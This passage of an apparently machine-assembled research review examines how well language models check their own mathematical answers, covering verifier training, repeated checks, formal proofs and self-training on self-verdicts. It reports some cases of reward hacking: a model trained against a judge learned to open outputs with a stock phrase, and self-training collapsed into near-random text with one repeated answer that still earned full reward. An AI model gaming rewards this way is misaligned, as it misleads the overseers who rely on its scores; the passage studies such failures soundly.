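Training and extra computation can both improve self-checks, but researchers have shown little improvement on problems the model cannot solve. Training often leaves out the problems a model never solves. Methods that use more computation mostly choose among several answers, which helps only if one of them is correct. Some methods lower the false acceptance rate just by making the verifier stricter, so it also rejects more correct answers. Formal proofs checked by software are the main exception. The software is equally reliable on easy and hard problems, but someone still has to check that the proof is of the right statement.

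### Rewarding correct verdicts

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters purely to judge their own answers. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly rewarded outputs more likely. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 mathematics problems, and a program compared them with an answer key. The model then judged a selection of these answers, half of them correct, and received a reward for each verdict that matched the key.

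For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the models to solve the problems. All the models then judged solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Training to verify raised the smallest model's accuracy at judging from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training to solve hardly changed it. Training to solve lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 4.6 points but raised the largest model's by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training to verify. The finding that learning to solve doesn't improve checking is therefore weakest for the most capable model tested. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the models accepted fewer wrong answers.

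Learning to verify also made the models better at solving. Across six benchmarks, the models trained to verify were about as accurate as those trained to solve, and the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions were about a quarter as long.

Chen and colleagues discarded every problem from the training set on which all eight answers were wrong, because they expected such problems to exceed the model's ability. A problem with a 2% pass rate would be discarded 85% of the time. The models therefore had little practice on problems where they should reject every answer. The even split between correct and wrong answers may also have taught them to expect about half of all answers to be right, when far fewer are right on hard problems.

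The 2025 AIME problems were among the hardest in the test. The smallest model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and adding its verdicts to a majority vote raised its score from 3.3% to 6.7%, or from one problem solved to two, out of 30.

### Solving again or checking the given solution

In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to alternate between solving a problem and checking their answer until they judged an answer correct. The models first learned from a few thousand examples containing one or more wrong attempts, each followed by a check that identified the mistake, and then a correct attempt. Reinforcement learning then rewarded either correct final answers or each correct attempt and each correct check.

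The researchers noticed that models asked to check an answer tended to solve the problem again, even when told not to. They compared this with a "confirmative" check, which examines the given solution without re-solving the problem. The table shows how the models judged their first answers to problems from the MATH benchmark. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates. As before, d′ measures how well a verifier separates correct answers from wrong ones, and a negative c means it leans towards accepting.

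| Model | Type of check | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Solving again | 87.3% | 33.0% | 1.58 | −0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Confirmative | 77.3% | 21.8% | 1.53 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2-7B | Solving again | 90.2% | 32.6% | 1.75 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2-7B | Confirmative | 76.2% | 30.0% | 1.24 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Solving again | 91.2% | 43.3% | 1.52 | −0.59 |
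| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Confirmative | 82.8% | 32.0% | 1.42 | −0.24 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that solving again is biased towards acceptance, probably because the earlier solution influences the new attempt. They therefore chose the confirmative check for training. It accepted fewer wrong answers, but its d′ was lower in all three models, so the improvement came from a stricter threshold. For Qwen2-7B, the acceptance rate was 14 points lower for correct answers and less than 3 points lower for wrong ones.

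The confirmative checks also seem to have become less accurate after the first attempt. Llama's were right on about 77% of correct first answers and 78% of wrong ones, but only 65.7% of the time overall, so its checks of later attempts must have been much less accurate. The model makes a later attempt only after rejecting an answer, so these checks presumably involved harder problems.

Reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's verdicts on its own answers, but the researchers measured this on MATH, which also supplied much of the training data. On harder benchmarks, they report only whether the final answers were correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 5 correct answers on the 2024 AIME to 7 or 8, depending on the type of reinforcement learning, while the other two models gained at most one correct answer. As in Chen and colleagues' study, each model's training left out the problems that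 were too hard for it.

### A trained judge of proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for proofs. Mathematicians scored proofs of olympiad-style problems as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier wrote an analysis of each proof and predicted the mathematicians' score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the predicted score and the mathematicians' score.

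A verifier can still earn this reward by correctly giving a flawed proof a score of 0 but inventing the flaw, as many of the verifiers in *When Verification Fails* did. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second check, called meta-verification, to judge whether the faults described in an analysis were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The second check's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed just as accurate. But because the same check was used in the reward, its ratings may overstate the improvement.

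The researchers then trained a solver, using the verifier's scores as rewards. At first, when the solver had to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on its assessment. A solver that writes a worthless proof receives 0.24 if it accurately describes what is wrong and nothing if it rates the proof as complete. A complete proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

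This reward encourages a solver to reject its wrong answers even on problems it never solves. But if the verifier misses a flaw, the solver gets a higher reward for calling the proof correct than for reporting the flaw.

For the hardest problems, the trained model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones until one proof passed all 64 checks or it had done 16 rounds. According to the mathematicians who graded the results, it fully solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam.

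Shao and colleagues report that the model's proofs of the problems it solved passed all 64 checks, and that it typically identified the real faults in its other proofs. A reliable self-check should do both, but the second finding covers only the four problems in the three contests that the model did not fully solve. The training problems also came largely from olympiads and team selection tests, so results from these contests don't show whether the verifier works on harder problems.

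Passing 64 checks is strong evidence only against errors that a single check has a reasonable chance of finding. If each check independently has a 99% chance of missing an error, all 64 will miss it more than half the time. If the model cannot recognise the error at all, no number of checks will find it.

### Checking the same answer many times

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) used repeated checks with no additional training. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, wrote 200 answers to each question and checked the promising ones 50 times each. In each check, it rewrote the answer as a theorem with supporting lemmas and looked for errors. The procedure returned the answer that passed the largest share of its checks. If the best few were nearly tied but disagreed, the model compared them in pairs.

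A model generated 200 answers to each of 15 AIME questions. A single attempt got one question right, choosing the most common answer got four right, and choosing an answer by repeated checking got eight right. For four of the questions, all 200 answers were wrong, so repeated checking could only return a wrong answer.

One of these questions shows self-verification working close to the limit of the solver's ability. It asks how many triples of nonnegative whole numbers satisfy a + b + c = 300 and

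a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000.

The answer is 601, which Gemini gave in only one of its 200 attempts, while it answered 1 in 124 of them. The solution with the right answer passed 98% of its checks, and no solution that answered 1 passed more than 36%. Refuting the answer 1 is much easier than solving the problem, because it takes only two triples that work, such as (100, 100, 100) and (100, 0, 200).

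The success still depended on one of the attempts being correct. Without that attempt, the procedure would have returned 6, the answer from the next-best solution, which passed 76% of its checks. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of being correct, all 200 will be wrong more than a third of the time.

When Zhao and colleagues combined 20 of Gemini's checks into one verdict, Gemini accepted 17% of wrong answers to hard MATH questions and 7% of wrong answers to AIME questions. The AIME result covers only six questions, so it is weak evidence that false acceptance falls as questions get harder. The researchers set the threshold for accepting an answer to balance false acceptances against false rejections, which requires answers already labeled correct or incorrect.

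Repeating a check and taking the majority verdict helps when a single check is usually right, but can make a verifier worse on errors it usually misses. If one check finds an error 70% of the time, a majority of five independent checks finds it 84% of the time. If one check finds it only 30% of the time, the majority finds it 16% of the time. Zhao and colleagues saw both effects when they tested other models on difficult cases left over from their experiments. Taking the majority of five checks lowered o1-preview's false acceptance rate from 31% to 21%, but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 77.5% to 82.5%.

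Comparing answers gives the model new information, because a disagreement shows where one of the answers may have gone wrong. The comparisons raised the number of correct answers from 457 to 467 out of 500 on MATH and from seven to eight out of 15 on AIME. Comparing cannot help if all the answers share the same mistake.

### Combining different verifiers

Using several different models is another way to catch errors that one model keeps missing. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a method that combines the verdicts of many imperfect verifiers. Because verifiers vary widely in quality, Weaver discards the worst and gives the better ones more weight. In one experiment, 33 models judged answers by Llama 3.3 70B.

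Estimating each verifier's accuracy would normally require many labels. Weaver uses labels for only about 1% of the data, which give an estimate of the share of answers that are correct, p. It works out the rest from how often the verifiers agree, on the assumption that their errors are independent. Two verifiers with correct acceptance rates t₁ and t₂ and false acceptance rates f₁ and f₂ then accept the same answer with probability

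P(both accept) = p·t₁·t₂ + (1 − p)·f₁·f₂.

Suppose half of the answers are correct, and each of two verifiers accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Each accepts 60% of all answers, so if their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept the same 36% of answers. Under the formula, they both accept the same 45%. Weaver treats the extra 9 points of agreement as a sign of accuracy.

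Verifiers also agree more often when they make the same mistakes. Suppose the two verifiers both accepted the same 20% of wrong answers, instead of the 9% expected from independent errors. Assuming the two were equally good, the calculation would then put their correct acceptance rate at 98% and their false acceptance rate at 22%, which would make both look better than they are.

Hard problems make this worse. For two equally good verifiers with independent errors, the extra agreement is p(1 − p)(t − f)², where p is the share of answers that are correct, and t and f are the rates at which each verifier accepts correct and incorrect answers. When only 1% of the answers are correct, the extra agreement falls from 9 points to about 0.4, so even a few shared mistakes would outweigh it.

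Weaver raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B to 87.7%, about the level of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. But it always picks one of the sampled answers, so this result doesn't show how well it would reject wrong answers when the solver never finds a right one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also rely on a group of outside models, which compensates for weak self-verification more than it improves it.

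### When a model acts on its verdicts

Repeated checking can do harm if the model revises every answer it rejects. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters write solutions one step at a time. If a model rejected its answer, it identified the first wrong step and tried again from there. This raised accuracy by 20 to 40% when the researchers used an answer key to choose which answers to correct.

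When the models used their own verdicts instead, they caught more wrong answers in later rounds but also rejected many more correct ones. This may be partly because problems whose answers a model readily accepts leave the process early, so later rounds include only problems on which it has already rejected at least one answer.

The researchers tried to improve the verdicts by running nine checks per round and varying the number of objections required. The table shows results averaged over rounds.

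| Rule for rejecting an answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check objects | 31.7% | 66.9% | 6.2% | 10.9% |
| Any of nine objects | 5.4% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 21.4% |
| Most of nine object | 29.8% | 69.9% | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| All nine object | 65.3% | 94.6% | 3.5% | 6.0% |

Taking the majority verdict of nine checks worked only slightly better than using one check. The stricter and more lenient rules mostly traded one kind of error for the other, and under every rule the share of correct answers made wrong was larger than the share of wrong answers corrected. The net effect also depends on the model's starting accuracy. At the rates for a single check, revising would raise accuracy for a model that starts below about 36%. Those rates are averages, though, and may be worse on problems hard enough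 to keep a model's starting accuracy that low.

As a partial remedy, Samanta and colleagues went back to the first answer if the model never accepted a revision or could not locate the error it had reported. This produced a net improvement in nearly every round. But on a problem the model cannot solve, the user receives an answer the model has already rejected, without being told so.

### Breaking a proof into small claims

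A long proof may be easier to check if each part states exactly what it assumes and what it proves. In the method that Barkallah and colleagues call pseudo-formalization, a model rewrites a proof as short modules in ordinary language, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model checks the modules one at a time, assuming that the earlier results each one relies on are correct, and then decides which objections are serious enough to reject the proof.

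One solution to an olympiad problem proved that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treated this as proof that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That does not follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The rewritten proof put the earlier result next to the lemma that misused it, and the verifier caught the mistake.

Splitting up a solution for checking does not help by itself. When Zhao and colleagues had Gemini check parts of an answer in separate conversations, its false acceptance rate rose from 17% to 23% on MATH and from 7% to 14% on AIME. Barkallah and colleagues also got worse results when they checked the original steps in isolation. The modules probably work better because each one includes the premises needed to judge it.

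This method is one of the few remedies that helped more on harder material. With GPT-5.4 mini on olympiad and Putnam proofs, it found about as many wrong steps as an ordinary check (roughly 90% after eight runs) but made fewer false objections. On 100 research papers with known errors, it found clearly more errors than the ordinary check but still missed about 40% of them after eight runs. On the refereed proofs in FirstProofGradingBench, eight further checks of the rewritten proofs raised the share of errors found only from 66% to at most 71%.

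The rewriting can also introduce or conceal mistakes. If the original proof skips a step and the model fills it in, the verifier may approve an argument that the solver never made. In Barkallah and colleagues' method, the model can compare the two versions and repair any differences, but it can make mistakes in this comparison too.

### Certifying some answers and declining the rest

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that can decline to answer. One model rewrites an answer as a series of steps, each justified by a citation, a calculation or information in the problem. Other models judge the steps, and the system certifies the answer if they accept every one. Otherwise, it attempts a limited number of repairs and declines to answer if they fail.

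The main version used two open models, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. On the science questions in GPQA, 56.3% of the solver's first answers were correct, compared with 87.6% of certified answers, but the system certified only 35% of attempts. In three runs on 100 questions, about 131 first answers were wrong, and the system certified 13 wrong answers. This suggests a false acceptance rate of around 10%, although the figure is approximate because the solver could try up to three answers.

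On the harder AIME problems, 18 of 19 certified answers were correct, compared with about half of the first answers. However, the judges may have contributed little to this improvement. Of 90 attempts, 69 ended in technical errors, mostly because the system got stuck. Of the 21 that finished, the system certified 19 and recorded a decline for the other two. If it gets stuck more often on problems that the solver gets wrong, technical errors could raise precision even if the judges accept almost everything.

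In another test, on 100 problems, a different version of the system also made many of its refusals without judging the answer. Of the 88 attempts that finished, 52 failed because the model could not rewrite the answer in the required form, so no judge saw it. These refusals are not evidence that the answers were wrong.

A simple vote produced similar results on GPQA. Gupta and colleagues sampled eight answers per question, which used about as many output tokens as the certification system, and kept the 35 questions with the strongest agreement. The chosen answer was correct on 29 of them, or 82.9%. The difference from 87.6% is well within the margin of error.

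A certified answer can also be correct for the wrong reasons. When outside models reviewed the 105 certified GPQA solutions without the answer key, they accepted only 61 to 68%, depending on how Gupta and colleagues combined the reviews. The researchers had no human experts to settle these disagreements, so some of the rejected solutions may have been sound.

### Proofs that software can check

A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs without relying on the model's judgement. The model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean checks every step against fixed rules. Lean accepts only proofs that establish the formal statement, unless it has a bug or the proof adds improper assumptions. Its false acceptance rate for that statement is therefore close to zero, however hard the problem is.

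Formal proofs can be checked reliably, but they are hard to produce. Barkallah and colleagues point out that formal libraries still lack much of modern mathematics, and that translating research proofs can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance. A model may therefore write a correct proof in ordinary language but fail to formalize it.

Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the person who posed the problem intended. In the AIME problem about triples, a model could formally prove that (100, 100, 100) satisfies both equations. Lean would accept the proof, but the problem is to count all the triples that satisfy them. Other mismatches are harder to notice. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may change its meaning. A translation can also include assumptions that contradict each other, such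 as that three numbers are all greater than 100 and add up to 300. Any conclusion follows from such assumptions, so a valid proof would not show whether the answer to the original problem is correct.

Gupta and colleagues therefore note that someone must check formal statements against the original problems. If the solver writes the statement, a misreading of the problem can end up in both the statement and the proof, and the program will still accept the proof. An expert can prevent this by writing the statement before the solver begins. The statement is often much shorter than the proof, so an expert may be able to check it even when the proof is too long or difficult to follow.

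## What happens when a model's verdicts on its own work replace labels?

When a model trains on its own verdicts instead of labels, its accuracy tends to rise for a while and then stall or collapse, because training reinforces the wrong answers that the model accepts. People most want a model's verdict on answers they cannot check, such as long research proofs. But measuring the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the model accepts, requires someone to know which answers are wrong, so the rate is hardest to measure where people would rely on the verdicts most.

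### One round of self-training

In a round of self-training, a model writes answers and judges them, and developers then train it to imitate the ones it accepted. In the first section's worked example, a model with a pass rate of 10% would accept 90 correct answers and 270 wrong ones out of 1,000. Three quarters of the 360 training targets would be wrong, but the round still helps, because a model that learned to reproduce these targets exactly would be right 25% of the time instead of 10%.

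The effect of further rounds depends on which wrong answers the model accepts. If the model had the same 30% chance of accepting every wrong answer, each round would triple the odds of a correct answer, and the pass rate would climb from 25% to 50%, 75% and 90%. If instead 270 of the 900 wrong answers shared a mistake that the model always overlooks, and it always rejected the other 630, then 75% of its answers would contain that mistake after one round. The model would accept all of them, so its false acceptance rate would rise from 30% to 100%, and a second round would lower the pass rate from 25% to 23%.

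If the model's pass rate on a problem is zero, every training target is wrong from the start. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the wrong answers it has judged correct. Its samples agree more often, and a user could easily mistake that agreement for a sign that they are right.

When models accept a wrong answer, they seem to be overlooking the same mistake each time more than erring by chance. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge the same answer 64 times. The larger models' verdicts hardly varied for most answers, so a model that accepts a wrong answer once will often accept it again.

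### Repeated rounds

Song and colleagues also ran several rounds of self-training on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote out each check and ended it with a yes-or-no verdict. The accuracy gain from checking fell to almost nothing within two or three rounds, about equally fast at every size. With one-word verdicts, the 7-billion-parameter model's gain disappeared after a single round. Part of the two smallest models' first-round improvement came from learning the required answer format, not from better reasoning.

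Over the rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k. The model solved some problems more reliably but could no longer solve others even occasionally. Song and colleagues suggest that it may fail to recognise rare correct answers and settle on wrong ones. When they replaced its verdicts with the answer key, pass@k no longer fell. When they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the verifier, pass@k fell again. This supports their explanation, since the larger model still accepted some wrong answers and the answer key accepted none.

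Strozzi (2026) found in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* that pass@k can also fall when the checker makes no mistakes. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote short programs to transform text, such as names or dates, given two examples of the input and output. An interpreter ran each program, and the training set included only those that also worked on further examples the model had not seen. The table compares the model before training and after two rounds.

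| Tasks | Attempts per task | Solved before training | Solved after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

With 64 attempts per task, the original model solved more tasks than the trained one in all four training runs. Strozzi concludes that self-training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but didn't extend what it could solve. A task that the model solves once in 64 attempts contributes few training examples, so training can make that solution rarer even if every example is correct. A fall in pass@k therefore doesn't prove that a model trained on false acceptances. Strozzi's experiment covers one small model and one kind of task, and it doesn't explain why Song and colleagues saw no such fall with an answer key.

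The experiment also shows that a weaker checker would have accepted wrong programs. On 11% of the easier tasks, the original model wrote at least one program that fitted the two visible examples but never wrote a correct one in 64 attempts. If the checker had used only those two examples, all the training targets for these tasks would have been wrong.

### Rewarding the most common answer

A model can also supply its own labels without giving verdicts. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each mathematics problem and treated the most common one as correct. They then used reinforcement learning to reward every answer that matched it. This resembles using a verifier that solves the problem again and compares answers, except that their method compares each answer with 31 others.

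At first, accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as it did with real labels, and it peaked at roughly double the original model's accuracy. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition-level problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training with real labels kept improving the model. After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Because all its answers agreed, it earned nearly the maximum reward.

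*Co-rewarding* reports the same sharp decline in three other Qwen models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples in which a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way received full reward for a wrong final answer. In the first, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the second, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0.

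*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a given problem, this kind of training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. When a problem is too hard for the model, the most likely answer is almost always wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues suspect that harder problems make the model collapse sooner. It collapsed earlier on DAPO than on the easier MATH problems, but the two sets also differ in other ways. Better evidence comes from training on only the easiest third of DAPO, which delayed the collapse and gave results comparable to training with real labels on the whole set. The researchers could select these problems without labels by taking those on which the model's answers agreed most often, which leaves out the problems the model cannot solve.

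Another remedy was to use the original model's most common answer to each problem as a fixed label. This made training much more stable, because the model could no longer change the labels by changing its answers. Stopping training early also worked, and needed labels for only 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems.

The model's own labels may account for less of the early gains than it appears. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the same model's score on a MATH benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards may have helped because the model had already seen the test problems in training. They helped much less on AIME 2025, one of the three tests that Shafayat and colleagues averaged.

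### How much error can training tolerate?

Reinforcement learning can tolerate many wrong rewards if the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% were wrong.

In theory, random errors slow learning by a factor of

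J = t − f,

where t and f are again the verifier's correct and false acceptance rates. The worked example's verifier, with rates of 90% and 30%, would slow learning to 60% of its normal speed. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. For the same J, false acceptances do somewhat more damage than false rejections.

Wrong labels do more harm when they match the model's own mistakes than when they are random. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, researchers replaced correct labels with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower with 10% of the labels wrong and 9.8 points lower with all of them wrong. Pass@k fell below that of the original model for every k above 1. Methods that correct for random errors did not help, even when the researchers gave them the true error rate.

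The worst errors are those a model can learn to trigger. One language model used as a judge tended to accept answers that opened with a stock phrase. When another model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs came to consist of the phrase "Thought Process:". A low false acceptance rate before training does not prevent this, because training makes answers that exploit the error more common.

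On a problem that the model cannot solve, random false acceptances reward a different wrong answer each time, so their effects largely cancel out. Self-verification is more likely to reward the same wrong answer every time, so the encouraging results on random errors are weak evidence of how well it would work.

Wrong labels can still produce mostly correct rewards. In one experiment in the survey, the most common answer to each problem served as its label. Only 37% of these labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers did not match the wrong label. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that wrong majority votes can improve reasoning. But if all 32 answers to a problem are wrong and the most common one appears six times, 81% of the rewards are right because the other 26 answers correctly receive none,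 yet all six rewarded answers are false acceptances. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when a model's own rewards can replace outside checks, but describes the wider question as unsettled.

Training without labels can make a model unable to solve problems it could solve before, even when its average accuracy doesn't fall. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models trained this way. Their accuracy on single attempts stayed flat or rose slightly, but they lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it on only 0.7%.

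### Correcting a judge with a few labels

A developer who wants to measure how often a model is right, rather than train it, could combine many verdicts from a judge with a few labels, which cost more. The share of answers that the judge accepts gives a first estimate. The labels show how far off the verdicts are on average, and the developer corrects the estimate by that amount.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on how many labels a judge model's verdicts can save. If the verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers, even the best method of using labels to correct the verdicts saves at most half of the labels, however many verdicts the judge gives. The theorem assumes that every answer and verdict is simply right or wrong, that the labeled answers are a random sample, and that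 the correction method gives the right result on average.

When a model judges its own answers, evaluators still need labels to measure how often its verdicts are wrong. If the verdicts are wrong at least as often as the answers, measuring the verdicts' errors takes nearly as much work as measuring the answers' errors.

With unlimited verdicts, the share of labels saved equals the squared correlation between the verdicts and the truth. For a model with accuracy p and a judge that accepts a share s of all its answers,

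share of labels saved = p(1 − p)(t − f)² / (s(1 − s)).

The table applies this to a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones.

| Model's accuracy | Answers the judge accepts | Verdicts that are right | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 88% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 38% |
| 10% | 36% | 72% | 14% |
| 1% | 31% | 70% | 2% |

Only the top row meets the theorem's conditions, because in the other rows the judge is right more often than the model. In the top row, 760 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are about as informative as 1,000 labels alone. The theorem does not limit the savings on hard problems, but the same formula shows that this judge saves hardly any labels when the model is right 1% of the time.

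In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that using models as judges saved less than half of the labels, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. They note that the savings can be larger when judging is much easier than doing the task.

Without correction, a judge can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing a model's answers with its own, 80 of which are right. A model that gets those 80 questions and 10 others right agrees with the judge on 90. A better model that gets the same 80 and 15 others right agrees on only 85, because it disagrees with the judge on the 15 questions the judge gets wrong and it gets right.

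*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses the judge's acceptance rates directly, with an extension for judges that do worse on some kinds of output. On hard problems, a small error in these rates greatly changes the estimate of the model's accuracy. If a judge accepts 36% of all answers and 90% of correct ones, a false acceptance rate of 30% implies that the model is right 10% of the time, while a rate of 35% implies less than 2%.

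### Estimating false acceptance without labels

Researchers can estimate the false acceptance rate on problems nobody can label by measuring it on easier problems and extending the trend. This assumes that the verifier checks hard answers in much the same way as easy ones, but on hard problems it may switch from comparing answers with its own correct solution to judging whether an argument sounds plausible. The trend for short answers may also not apply to proofs, and Song and colleagues warn that the best threshold for accepting answers on one task may not be the best on another. Researchers can test the method by hiding the labels for their hardest labeled problems and predicting the rate from the rest, but success would not show that the trend continues beyond those problems.

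Researchers can also plant errors in correct solutions and count how many the verifier accepts. The more closely the planted errors resemble the model's own, the more useful this count is. Gemma, for example, accepted more of its own wrong trivia answers than of plausible wrong answers from another model, although its own all came from questions it had failed. Planting errors also requires correct solutions, which people lack for the hardest problems.

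For proofs, researchers can avoid this difficulty by altering a theorem so that it is false. Any proof of it that the model accepts is then a false acceptance. Famous unsolved problems work almost as well, since nearly every proof a model offers will be wrong. But the model might reject a proof because it recognises the famous problem, and proofs of false statements may contain cruder errors than failed proofs of true ones.

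The same reasoning gives an estimate of the false acceptance rate whenever the pass rate is known to be low. If a model accepts 30% of its answers to a set of problems and is right at most 5% of the time, it must accept between 26% and 32% of its wrong answers. Contradictions reveal some errors even if the pass rate is unknown. A model that accepts both 6 and 24 as the number of divisors of 360 has made at least one false acceptance. This test misses the mistakes that a model makes every time, which are the most dangerous ones in self-training.

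Some answers become checkable later, when an event happens or a mathematician publishes a proof. Developers could record a model's verdicts now and score them then. But people will probably resolve the easier problems first, so early results would tend to overstate how well the model checks its work. By the time the harder answers arrive, developers may have replaced the model. Rerunning the test on the new model would be unreliable, because its training text may include the answers.

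Expert audits of a random sample need the fewest assumptions about the model, but they take a lot of expert time. If experts find 300 wrong answers in a random sample and the model accepted none of them, they can be 95% confident that its false acceptance rate is below about 1%. At the pace of the experts in *Hard2Verify*, marking 300 solutions would take about 750 hours.

An audit also fails if the experts miss the same errors as the model, since those false acceptances then count as correct answers. Leaving out answers on which experts disagree could hide the errors that are hardest to spot. If experts examine only accepted answers, they can measure the check's precision but not its false acceptance rate. On very hard problems, they can estimate that rate by assuming that all rejected answers were wrong, which is nearly true when the pass rate is close to zero.

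### Making use of an imperfect check

A self-check with a high false acceptance rate can still save experts a lot of work. In the example with a pass rate of 10%, experts who read all 1,000 answers would find 100 correct ones. If they read only the 360 that the model accepted, they would find 90, reading four answers for each correct one instead of ten. A wrong answer would reach a user or a training set only if the experts also missed the error.

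An exact checker can take the place of experts in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards a model's most common answer only if the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof of it. Average scores on nine benchmarks nearly matched those from training with real labels. One model, for example, averaged 35.40, compared with 35.56 when trained with labels. The method depends on translating answers correctly into formal statements, and a problem whose answer the model cannot prove yields no reward.

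Declining to answer helps in a similar way. Aletheia, for example, gave no answer to four of ten research problems. A model that declines most hard problems can be useful even if it wrongly rejects many correct answers, as long as the few it accepts are reliable. Dorner and colleagues caution that letting a judge skip cases can bias comparisons between models, so accuracy on the remaining answers is informative only if readers also know what share the judge skipped.

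Labeling only some of the problems may be enough to keep self-training from collapsing. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Even an inaccurate outside verifier can help if training doesn't use its verdicts to remove answers. One verifier, whose accepted answers were right only 25 to 39% of the time, improved on plain majority voting when its verdicts were used to give some votes more weight, but made results worse when they were used to remove answers.

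More outside checking is necessary once a model can exploit an error. In another experiment in the survey, consulting a perfect checker every ten training steps was enough when the error would only have stalled progress. When the model could exploit the error, preventing a collapse took a check every two steps, and even then the model kept producing answers that exploited it.
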